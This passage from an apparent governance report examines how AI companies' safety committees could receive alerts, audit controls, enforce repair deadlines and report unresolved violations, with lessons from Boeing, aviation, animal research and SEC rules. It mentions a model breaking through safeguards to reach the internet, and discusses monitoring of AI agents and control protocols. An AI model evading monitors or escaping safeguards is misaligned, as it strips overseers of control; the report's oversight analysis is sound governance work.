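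People outside the company had similar trouble. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to DT Next. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history. The report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty program until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly.

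OpenAI fixed the flaw, but few outsiders have friends at the company. Staff who sort incoming reports can misjudge a tip and stall it, and a security chief may take it as criticism of his own work. A committee can guard against both problems by having its own address for outside reports, or by receiving a list of every tip the company has rejected or left unanswered for more than, say, two weeks.

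### Rules that remove the choice

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring software to many more tests and training runs and changed how it responds to alerts. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end tests when nobody answers the page.

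The new rule reverses the burden of proof applied in June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A test should now stop unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. According to Metz and Stone, the agents did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. A committee that meets once a month could not have intervened in time, so people or software on duty have to make the immediate pause.

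OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made this estimate after improving the monitors with what it learned from the incident, so it may not hold for the next one. In September OpenAI disclosed that a new model had broken through its latest safeguards and reached the internet. DT Next reports that a review then found other unauthorized connections that nobody had detected.

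OpenAI is also writing a protocol for misbehaving models. Its outline says the protocol will define which behavior staff must escalate, how they should respond at each level of severity, which teams take part, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. The last element addresses the July restart, when the people approving it did not have all the relevant information. None of the four elements is a duty to notify the SSC, so even if the protocol worked perfectly, the committee could still learn about an incident only when management chose to mention it.

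A short referral rule for the committee could have two requirements. Any unplanned internet access by a model under test would be reported to the committee's staff within 24 hours, and no test could restart after a security incident until the staff had received a written account of it. The May sighting would have triggered the first requirement more than six weeks before the attack. The second would have applied on 7 July, and whoever wrote the account would have had a reason to look up earlier incidents involving the same server.

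Such rules produce many false alarms. A committee of part-time directors could not read hundreds of alerts a week, and might start to treat the serious ones as routine. Its staff would need to handle most alerts and pass only the most serious to members. They should also keep a list of the alerts the company closed without action, and check a sample. Otherwise a security team could keep a serious incident from the committee by giving it a low rating.

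### Auditors who report to the board

Alerts, complaints and tips depend on somebody passing them on, whereas internal auditors can look for problems themselves. Internal audit, common at listed companies and banks, is a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how it might work at AI developers. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. A testing team's manager would therefore have no say over whether the auditors examined the team.

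Auditors can work at three levels. The first is the models themselves, where they might check whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it should. The second is the systems around the models, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. The third is governance, including safety committees, the escalation of problems and the power to override a decision. Governance is the cheapest to audit, but the findings can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it still failed to repair a known flaw. An auditor who had read only the procedures might have approved them.

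At OpenAI, an auditor checking incident response could have asked for a list of every security alert closed in the past quarter, showing who closed each one and why. The June decision would have been on that list. The auditor could then have interviewed the on-call staff and taken the finding to the board or the SSC without asking their managers for permission.

An internal audit might still have come too late. Gomez and colleagues note that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. If one had begun on the day of the May sighting, it would probably have finished around the time of the attack or later. Internal audit is therefore better at finding broken reporting channels than at stopping an incident already under way. Continuous auditing,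 in which software checks records as they arrive, would be faster, but it needs specialist staff and close oversight of the software.

Management can also interfere with auditors by denying them documents or cutting their budget. Auditors employed by the company know it well and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may see less of the sensitive material and may want to sell the company other services. The paper favors keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. It also warns against letting former safety staff audit controls they recently designed.

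All of this is a proposed design, and the paper has no results from such a department at an AI company. In December 2025 the paper reported little evidence that outside checks on AI developers went beyond specific technical questions to cover how the companies were run or whether they followed their safety frameworks.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

A company whose internal reports double has not necessarily become more dangerous, though an executive may read the increase that way. The best evidence for this comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2020. They obtained records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other businesses, covering more than a million reports from people at publicly traded American companies. They compared how heavily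 each company used its system with the lawsuits and fines it later faced.

Companies with more internal reports tended to have less legal trouble. In a 2018 summary for the Harvard Business Review, the two researchers reported that an increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

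The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has, but also on whether employees know where to report them and expect someone to listen. A company with three reports a year may be unusually safe, or its staff may have given up on reporting. If companies differ more in their employees' willingness to report than in wrongdoing, the ones with the most reports can easily be the better run ones. Managers at those companies also hear about problems while they are still easy to fix.

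Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines at random, so their study can't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble for other reasons. Many hotline reports also concern ordinary personnel disputes, so the study is weak evidence of how well a hotline would detect a rare technical failure. Still, the findings are a strong argument against rewarding managers for having few reports. A committee should probably worry more about a team that has reported nothing for a year than about one that reports every week.

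### The airline committee with a regulator at the table

In American aviation, the regulator sits on the committee that receives safety reports. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots, mechanics and other airline workers report mistakes and hazards, including their own violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, signs an agreement with each participating company and usually with the union. An event review committee with one member each from management, the union and the FAA considers the reports.

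The three members try to reach a consensus on whether to accept a report and what should happen next, such as extra training for a pilot or a clearer checklist for everyone. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA member decides. The airline therefore can't filter a report before the regulator sees it.

Workers would report little if the regulator used their reports to punish them, because the person who knows about a mistake is often the one who made it. So if the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not impose fines or suspend licenses for the violation described, at least where the agency had no other source for the information. The airline agrees not to use the report to discipline workers. Workers have to report promptly, generally within about a day. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for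 safety.

The program has given the FAA information it would otherwise have missed, but its effect on accidents is harder to establish because airlines adopted better training, better equipment and other reporting systems over the same years. A 2009 review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*, found that the FAA made little use of the reports to spot national trends, and that unclear guidance risked turning the program into an amnesty for people who did not deserve one. The program also depends on trust between the parties. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union could not agree on protection from discipline.

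An AI version would work best for honest misjudgments. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue could have reported their decision the next day without fear, and an official would have read the report before the attack. The program would not protect an executive who knowingly ordered a team to skip a promised test, so he would have little reason to report himself, and the committee would have to hear about him from someone else.

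## How a committee gets a violation fixed

A committee that has confirmed a violation usually can't fix it itself, because it doesn't run the teams or machines involved. It has to get management to fix it, and a written procedure makes that harder to put off.

The committee first issues a written finding that quotes the rule, gives the evidence and states what would count as a fix. Management then makes one person, rather than a department, responsible for the repair. The deadline comes from a severity table that the committee and management agreed on in advance, with perhaps 48 hours for an immediate danger to outsiders, two weeks for a failed safeguard and 90 days for missing paperwork. If the committee negotiated each deadline separately, the managers with the most influence would probably get the most time.

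Management replies in writing within a few days, either with a plan or with reasons for disputing the finding. When the person responsible for the repair reports that it is done, someone outside that person's team checks it. The committee then votes on whether to close the file. It also holds a vote if management's reply is inadequate. In both cases, the minutes record each member's vote and reasons.

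Some repairs need to be rechecked. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behavior to go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Logging and access controls change more slowly, so a committee might retest a model's refusals after a month and an access control after a year.

### An invented finding, from March to April

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that monitoring software will read the work of every AI agent with internet access and alert a person to signs of misbehavior. On 1 March, the committee's staff compare the list of running agents with the monitor's records and find that 300 agents on one research cluster have run without a monitor since January.

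The committee issues its finding the same day. The finding can be closed only when the monitor covers all 300 agents and catches at least 95 percent of planted examples of misbehavior. The 95 percent figure comes from the company's own technical standard. If the committee had chosen it, management could reply that the two sides merely disagreed about how much risk to accept. A failed safeguard carries a two-week deadline, so the repair is due on 15 March. The committee also orders the team to take the agents off the internet until then. Management makes the head of research computing responsible for the repair, and on 4 March she accepts the finding and promises to finish on time.

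On 11 March she asks for four more weeks because the monitor slows the agents down and she is waiting for new hardware. The committee asks what she has finished and whether the danger is contained. She has connected half the agents, and all of them are still offline. The committee gives her two more weeks, until 29 March, because she could finish sooner by running fewer agents. Requests for more time often involve a choice like this. The committee can be generous when nobody could do the work faster, but much stricter when the delay only protects another project.

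On 26 March she reports that the monitor covers every agent. The committee's staff confirm this, then plant 100 examples of misbehavior, and the monitor catches 71. She says the test is unfair because some examples use tricks that no real agent has tried. She may be right, and the committee shouldn't just trust its staff, who wrote the test. It gives an outside specialist one week to review the examples. Both sides chose him in January, before either had a stake in the answer. On 5 April he throws out nine of the 29 missed examples as unrealistic, which raises the monitor's score to 71 out of 91, or 78 percent.

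The committee votes on 6 April. One member wants to close the file because the monitor is already useful and will improve. The other four vote against closing it, so the issue is unresolved. The agents stay offline, and the board receives the finding, the owner's replies, the specialist's report and the minutes.

### When a violation counts as unresolved

The committee in this example voted on whether to close the file. It is better to treat every violation as unresolved once its deadline passes, unless the committee has voted to close it or extend the deadline. A member who wants to help management then has to vote on the record for one of those two options. If the committee instead had to vote to declare the issue unresolved, a tied vote or a canceled meeting would leave the violation open with no consequence.

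Management could still try to delay the deadline. It might refuse to name an owner, so the time allowed should run from the committee's finding, and the chief executive should own any repair that nobody else has taken on within two days. It might ask for repeated extensions, so each file should allow only one, no longer than the original deadline. A dispute over whether the fix works should add a week at most. A partial repair shouldn't reset the deadline, so the team in the earlier example that cut its users from 200 to 50 would still have missed it.

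A team could also fix a violation, wait for the committee to close the file and then repeat the violation. If the same violation recurs within a year, the committee should reopen the old file with its expired deadline.

The hardest evasion to stop is a company rewriting the safety framework it has broken and announcing that it now complies. The committee should judge a violation by the text in force when it happened, though management remains free to change the rule for the future. An executive also shouldn't be able to close a finding by signing a statement that the company accepts the risk. Such a statement is a sensible way to settle a disagreement about risk, but using it to close a violation would let management excuse itself from its own promises.

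A definition this strict will sometimes include trivial cases, such as a signature that arrives three days late. The committee can report minor unresolved issues to the board in a quarterly list and escalate only serious ones separately.

### Who sits on the committee, and how it votes

The procedure depends on committee members willing to vote against management. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the main design choices for a broader kind of body, which might also advise on research priorities or review new models. An outside board can be a separate legal entity whose decisions bind the company by contract. Even then, a company that ignores a decision faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. Inside boards get information more easily, but senior managers can disband them, and their members have less protection if they push for something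 unpopular. The researchers expected few companies to accept a strong outside board, because doing so would mean giving up power.

A committee that deals with violations could include both employees and outsiders. The employees would investigate, since they know which records exist and whom to ask, and the outsiders would hold most of the votes.

Outsiders who can only advise may have few options besides resigning. Axon, which makes tasers, did not consult its ethics board before announcing in 2022 that it was developing taser-equipped drones for schools. Nine of the board's eleven members publicly resigned, which effectively ended the board.

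Together, the members need enough technical skill to judge whether a test like the one in the example is fair. They also need staff. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year and relied on an outside group, the Policing Project, for research and drafting. The committee should also have its own lawyer, because the company's general counsel represents the company and may have to argue that a promise means less than it appears to.

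Voting rules can prevent action without anyone intending it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority requirement biases a board toward doing nothing. If a committee of seven needs a majority of all its members to refer an issue to an outside authority, and three are absent, the other four must all agree. Letting any member refer an issue alone would solve that problem, but one member with a grudge could then send every dispute to a regulator. A reasonable compromise is to let any member force a vote, let two members refer an ordinary violation, and let one refer a violation in the most serious category. That member would be using a committee power and would not have to become a whistleblower.

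Members should recuse themselves when their own team caused the violation or their pay depends on a project that the fix would delay. Several recusals could leave a small committee with too few people to vote, so it needs substitutes chosen in advance.

The power to stop work until a violation is fixed may matter more than any of the voting rules. Once the agents in the example were offline, each day of delay set back the research team, so the head of research computing had a reason to hurry. If they had stayed online, outsiders would have been at risk while she waited for hardware. The chair could be allowed to order a short pause alone, say for 72 hours, and the full committee could decide whether to extend it.

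None of this will work if management can dismiss members for using their powers. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never over the substance of a decision. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. But a board that does so, and whose members are hard to remove, may itself need oversight.

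### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known outside board with binding powers. In July 2026, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, recommended its main features to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They called for bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons, with funding the company cannot take back and members it cannot remove without cause. The company would have to respond publicly even to advice it rejected. They found Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but secretive, and noted that its trustees serve only one-year terms.

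According to Yoshino and Lemos, the board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta adopted about 75 percent of them in whole or in part.

Meta's compliance with the binding decisions is weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to withdraw a valuable model, because Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring a single post. The recommendations are a harder test because they can require changes to Meta's rules or systems. Meta kept the final say on these, and "in part" could cover anything from a major reform to a small concession. An AI company with the same arrangement would have to obey rulings on individual cases but could refuse the changes that might prevent later ones.

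The board's funding is more secure than most. Meta pays several years of funding into a trust in advance, so it can't easily punish the board for one unwelcome decision. But Meta presumably still decides whether to pay again when that money runs out.

Of the features the two members recommend, publishing the reasons for decisions would probably be the easiest for a safety committee to adopt. If a committee had already ruled in public that "deployment" includes use by employees, the head of research in the earlier example could not have argued otherwise. The committee would have to withhold some details until the violation was fixed, since a notice about 300 unmonitored agents would also help an attacker.

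### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing set up a board safety committee after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. There are now seven years of evidence about what happened after the committee was set up.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against them to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Her account of the facts draws on the shareholders' allegations and Boeing's own documents, because a judge at that early stage accepts well-supported allegations as true.

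By that account, Boeing's board had five standing committees before the crashes, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. Employees' safety concerns went to a Safety Review Board of mid-level managers and engineers, which had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He told the head of the 737 program that the military had shut down operations over far less. The program head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organization. The manager retired soon afterwards, and the directors never heard about his warning.

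Boeing also gave itself years to fix a known violation. In August 2017 it learned that an alert for faulty sensor readings worked only on planes whose buyers had paid $80,000 for an extra display, although the certified design required the alert on every plane. Boeing scheduled the repair for a software update in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. The alert did not work on either of the planes that crashed, though it might not have saved them. A committee with a severity table could hardly have allowed three years for the repair.

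The board held its first call after the first crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, after a legal update from the general counsel, the directors put off any investigation until regulators had finished theirs or the board decided one was appropriate. They set no date, and the second plane crashed about two weeks later.

Zurn ruled that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors breached their general duty of oversight, both by failing to set up a system for monitoring safety and by ignoring the warning of the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no court tried the allegations.

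### What Boeing's new committee changed

In April 2019 Boeing's board created a temporary committee to review how the company designed its planes. One director was the only board member present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. On the committee's advice, the board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August to oversee the design, manufacture and certification of aircraft. A month later, Boeing created a safety organization to investigate employees' concerns, which gave those concerns their first route to the board.

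Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing, and the FAA convened a panel of experts in 2023. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, credited Boeing with improvements, including a confidential reporting portal and a chief aerospace safety officer. But many employees didn't understand which reporting system to use or trust the portal to keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager, and the panel could not verify that anyone tracked those reports until the problem was solved. Managers who set employees' pay might also have to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command.

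The panel looked closely at the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized them to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether such reforms worked, Boeing had none. The panel asked Boeing to produce a plan within six months that addressed each recommendation and included dates. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

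In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. According to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), the FAA found hundreds of quality violations at two 737 plants between September 2023 and February 2024. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's delegated inspectors to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on schedule, even though the inspector had already concluded that the plane didn't meet the standards.

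The new committee gave directors a way to hear about safety, which the old board had lacked. More than four years later, some inspectors still lacked enough protection from pressure to meet the delivery schedule, and some factories lacked reliable quality checks. The case suggests that a board committee can work as designed and still have little effect on the factory floor. It doesn't show that the committee was useless, because outsiders can't tell how many violations it got fixed before they became news.

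The FAA, as the outside authority, used both fines and a limit on production. Under a 2015 settlement, Boeing paid the agency $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to carry out five years of improvements. Both crashes happened within those five years, and in 2021 the FAA demanded another $6.6 million. For the later violations it imposed the legal maximum of $3.1 million. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid in January 2026 but the payment did not become public until September. Senator Richard Blumenthal said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business. After the door plug incident, the FAA also limited 737 production to 38 planes a month, and it kept the limit until October 2025. Because Boeing had a long backlog of orders, the limit probably gave it a much stronger reason to fix its factories than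 the fines did.

Boeing says it has since changed how it decides when to stop work. In HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*, a repost of a newspaper report, Boeing's vice president of quality, Hector Silva, admits that each team once decided for itself whether to hold back an unfinished plane. Engineering, operations and quality staff now apply the same criteria. Silva says the change helped halve the amount of work done out of its proper place on the line, a common source of errors.

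In July 2026 the FAA again let Boeing certify its own newly built 737 MAX and 787 planes as fit to fly. The agency had spent eight months reviewing the company's production and quality systems (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In November, a new 737 production line passed an important regulatory step (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before the line could begin deliveries.

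## Committees and auditors that must report when management does not act

If the board does not resolve an issue that a committee has raised, the committee must decide whether to report it outside the company. In a few fields, American law requires such reports. A committee that oversees animal research must tell the government when a laboratory misses the deadline for fixing a serious problem. Auditors of listed companies must report certain illegal acts that the board leaves uncorrected. Securities law also lets a company set up a committee of directors that may report to the regulator but doesn't have to.

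### The 15-day rule in animal research

In 1989, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued a rule that comes close to the step missing from the examples in Braithwaite's 1982 article. A facility that experiments on animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act must have an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee. *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the facility's chief executive to appoint at least three members, including a veterinarian responsible for the animals and one person with no other connection to the facility.

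Every six months the committee inspects the places where animals live and reviews the whole program. It classifies each deficiency as minor or significant. A significant deficiency is one that is or may be a threat to the animals' health or safety. Each deficiency gets a correction plan with dates. If the facility falls behind the plan and a significant deficiency remains, the committee has 15 business days to report it in writing to the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) and to any federal agency that funds the work.

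Suppose a committee finds on 2 March 2026 that the ventilation in a rabbit room has failed. Guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) gives this kind of breakdown as an example of a significant deficiency. The plan calls for a repair by 13 March. If the ventilation still doesn't work after that date, the report is due by 3 April. The committee only has to check whether the ventilation was fixed on time, not judge whether management tried hard enough.

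Universities have written the duty into their own procedures. Mississippi State University's *Reporting of Failure to Correct Significant Deficiencies* (2008) covers only this duty. The University of Montana's *Deficiency Correction* counts the 15 days for reporting from the missed deadline. It also has a coordinator report unfinished corrections to the committee monthly. A committee relying only on those reports could learn of a missed deadline after the 15 days had passed.

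A majority of the members must sign each six-monthly report, which must include any minority views. The facility keeps the report and must show it to APHIS on request. An outvoted member can therefore record a concern where a federal inspector will probably read it, without becoming a whistleblower.

The rule has two weaknesses. The committee must send its report on a missed deadline through the Institutional Official, the manager who commits the facility to following the regulations, and the rule provides no procedure for the committee to follow if the official doesn't forward it. The rule does not, however, give the official power to block the report.

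The official also has a say in which deficiencies count as significant, and only those can lead to a report. At NIH's own laboratories, the committee consults management before it classifies a deficiency as significant, and consults the scientific director when it sets the correction plan. That may produce more realistic deadlines. But it also lets an official argue in March that the ventilation problem is minor, even if the official can't pause the deadline in April. The equivalent at the hypothetical AI company with 300 unmonitored agents would be to let the chief executive help decide whether the violation was serious.

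The committee can also suspend an experiment that departs from the approved plan, if a majority votes to do so at a meeting with a quorum. The Institutional Official must then correct the problem and send APHIS and the funder a full explanation. Management can't approve an experiment that the committee has rejected. But the committee generally may not set standards for how scientists design or conduct research. It applies the animal welfare rules, much as a safety committee would apply a company's published commitments.

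### What federal auditors found

In December 2014 the USDA Office of Inspector General published an audit of how well APHIS and the committees were doing their jobs. In fiscal years 2009 to 2011, APHIS veterinarians had cited 531 of 1,117 research facilities for 1,379 violations connected with their committees. Of these, 566 concerned poor review of proposed experiments, 727 concerned monitoring, and 86 concerned facilities' annual reports to the government on how many animals they used.

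In one case, a committee in North Carolina had approved an experiment that would induce diabetes in 10 rabbits. The researcher used 46, and 21 of them died. In Maryland, researchers had permission to place a few chili pepper flakes on an animal's cheek to make its eyes water, but dropped the flakes into its eyes.

The total of 1,379 probably overstates the committees' own failures, because a third of the violations concerned veterinary care, which is the attending veterinarian's job as much as the committee's. But inspectors also cited 118 facilities because the committee's six-monthly inspections were missing, incomplete or late. The 15-day rule applies only when a deadline passes, and if nobody inspects the rabbit room, nobody sets a deadline for fixing the ventilation.

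The committees were not much better at checking the figures sent to the government. At 13 of the 29 facilities the auditors visited, the annual report had the wrong number of animals or the wrong category of pain, or the facility lacked the records to support it. The auditors chose the 29 partly because of past violations and public complaints, so they don't represent laboratories in general. In the office's 2005 audit, 13 of 16 facilities had misreported their numbers.

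The auditors blamed poor training and the low priority that committees gave to monitoring. Most members were employees who did committee work on top of their main jobs. APHIS had surveyed its own inspectors in 2000, and they thought the committees were good at setting up structures and procedures but weaker at monitoring and follow-through. They still considered the rules generally effective, and the survey report advised against a major overhaul.

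APHIS agreed with the 2014 recommendations but often chose guidance over new rules. The auditors wanted committees with many violations to review ongoing experiments more often. The agency's lawyers said that annual reviews were enough to comply and that requiring more would mean changing the regulation. APHIS later revised its inspection manual and announced the change in *USDA Revises its Inspection Guide to Improve Oversight of Research Facilities*. The version of the regulation the auditors used required a review at least once a year, but the 2024 text requires a complete review only every three years.

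One of USDA's own laboratories, the Meat Animal Research Center, also had an inadequate animal care committee. After a New York Times article about the center, a panel reviewed its treatment of animals. The panel's most significant recommendations concerned the committee's failings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

The audit's findings on committees don't include how many reports they sent under the 15-day rule. Committees may send them often, or they may hardly ever need to because laboratories meet their deadlines. The audit did establish that many committees were failing at the earlier step of finding problems.

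A report to APHIS also had limited consequences at the time. The agency could fine a facility up to $10,000 per violation, but it had reduced penalties by an average of 86 percent from the maximum, which would leave $1,400 of a $10,000 fine. It had closed at least 59 cases involving grave or repeated violations when its own criteria called for keeping them open. Investigators often took about 20 months to finish a case. A laboratory that depends on federal grants may worry more about the copy of the report that goes to its funder.

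### Review boards for research on people

Hospitals and universities that experiment on people have similar committees, called institutional review boards, but the duty to report starts earlier. Under 45 CFR 46.108, an institution must have written procedures for promptly telling the board, its own officials and the federal government about serious or continuing noncompliance, unexpected problems that put people at risk, and any decision by the board to suspend or end its approval of a study. The report is due even if the institution has already fixed the problem. The regulation doesn't define "prompt" as a number of days.

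Animal research has a similar rule. The University of Montana's procedure requires the committee to promptly report serious or continuing noncompliance to the federal Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, in addition to its 15-day reporting duty to APHIS. Under AI incident reporting laws, the incident itself also triggers the duty to report, whether or not the company has dealt with it.

A duty to report the event itself gives officials more information, and management can't avoid a report by making a hurried repair. But it also gives the committee less leverage. An animal care committee can tell a manager that it won't report the ventilation to the government under the 15-day rule if the ventilation works by 13 March. A review board that has found serious noncompliance can't make that offer, and a researcher who knows this may be less willing to admit the problem to the board.

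### Auditors and the one-day clock

A *gatekeeper* is a professional, such as an auditor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act on wrongdoing found at a client. In 1995 Congress gave auditors such a duty by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who comes across a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board or its audit committee knows.

GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit agency of Congress, describes what happens if that doesn't work. The auditor must report to the board formally after reaching three conclusions:

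- The illegal act has a material effect on the company's financial statements.
- Senior management has not taken proper and timely steps to remedy it.
- The failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from the standard audit report.

The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of its notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. For example, if the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the board must notify the SEC by Tuesday, and an auditor that hasn't received the copy by then must send its report by Wednesday.

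The report must be in writing and goes to the SEC's chief accountant, who passes it to the enforcement division. The public doesn't see it. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every such report.

The one-day deadline starts only after the auditor has reached all three conclusions. Because the law doesn't say how many days count as "timely", an auditor can put off reporting by repeatedly deciding that management needs more time. The animal care committee, by contrast, has to commit to a date at the start, before it knows whether the laboratory will meet it.

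Auditors rarely used the procedure in its early years. According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), the SEC had received six reports by December 1999, almost four years after the duty took effect. By May 2003 it had received 29. In its most recent fiscal year, the SEC's enforcement division had handled about 600 cases, of which around 140 involved accounting or auditing. The auditors' reports can have prompted only a small share of such cases.

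By May 2003 the SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies that auditors had reported and was investigating ten more. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. In some of these, the company talked with the SEC and then fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction. In others, the company had gone out of business, left the stock market or had very few assets. These last cases may mean that some auditors reported only when the client was no longer worth keeping, although a failing company may also be more likely to ignore its auditor.

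### A committee that few companies set up

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the SEC also wrote rules for lawyers. A lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC and sees evidence of a material violation must report it to the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee or the full board. A company can also create a qualified legal compliance committee, and a lawyer who reports the evidence to that committee has no further duty.

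Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the committee then decides whether to investigate. If it does, it notifies the audit committee or the board and can hire experts. It then recommends a response by majority vote. If the company fails to carry out the recommendation in any important respect, a majority of the committee may notify the SEC. The rule sets no deadline for the company or the committee.

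Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company can respond appropriately to a lawyer's report by persuading the lawyer that no violation has occurred or by taking suitable steps to stop the violation. It can also, with the board's consent, have another lawyer review the evidence, provided that it then acts on that lawyer's recommendations or learns that it has an arguable defense. An honest company needs these options because the first lawyer may be wrong, but a company that wants to avoid a confrontation can use them to delay one for a long time.

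In 2003 the SEC estimated that 20 percent of companies under the rules would create such a committee. In its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2006), it admitted that this had been too high and cut the estimate to 10 percent. By 2011 it had reduced the estimate to 3.8 percent, or 637 companies. In its *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the SEC estimated about 3 percent, or 346 of 11,484 companies, based on how many had mentioned such a committee in their filings.

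Most of these committees are probably existing audit committees with a second title. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) points out that an audit committee qualifies, so a company doesn't need to recruit a separate one. Its search of American public company records found 20 companies with a stand-alone committee in 2004, when the idea was new, and only three by 2017: the trucking company ArcBest, the boat maker Brunswick and the bank Comerica.

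Fisch and Gentile (2003) warned that the new committees were unlikely to be effective unless directors had stronger incentives to monitor the company actively. Reporting to the committee relieves the lawyer of a duty and gives the directors one. Rosen (2005) wrote about companies' resistance to the committees in *Resistances to Reforming Corporate Governance*.

Armour and colleagues offer two further reasons, which apply to board compliance committees of every kind. Independent directors work part time, so a new committee takes hours away from something else. Advertising its efforts to obey the law may also make a company's investors worry, since they could take this as a sign that it expects trouble with the authorities. By 2017, fewer than 5 percent of American public companies had a board committee with "compliance" in its name. Prosecutors required one in only five of the 329 settlements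 and plea agreements with public companies that the researchers could read.

The SEC doesn't say how many of these committees have notified it. Its 2025 notice says only that the information "may be communicated" in the "rare cases" where a majority finds that the company did not act appropriately.

### Explanations for the small numbers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants gave GAO an innocent explanation for the lack of Section 10A reports. It said that when an auditor raises an illegal act, management or the board usually deals with it in time, often with a lawyer's help. The institute had not studied the question, and it represents the auditors whose conduct is at issue. But its explanation is plausible, because a board has good reason to act before the auditor formally reports to it, after which the SEC must be notified within two business days.

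The duty might also deter illegal acts, because executives know that the auditor has to report them. This effect would not show up in the number of reports.

Some auditors, however, failed to report. In its first review, GAO learned that the SEC had found seven other cases in which an auditor might have been required to report to it. The SEC decided that four involved no apparent illegal act and was pursuing enforcement in the other three. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, or about one for every four reports it had received. It could act only on the failures it learned of, which it looks for by, for example, reading the notices that companies must file when their auditor leaves. Companies filed about 2,800 of these notices in 2002.

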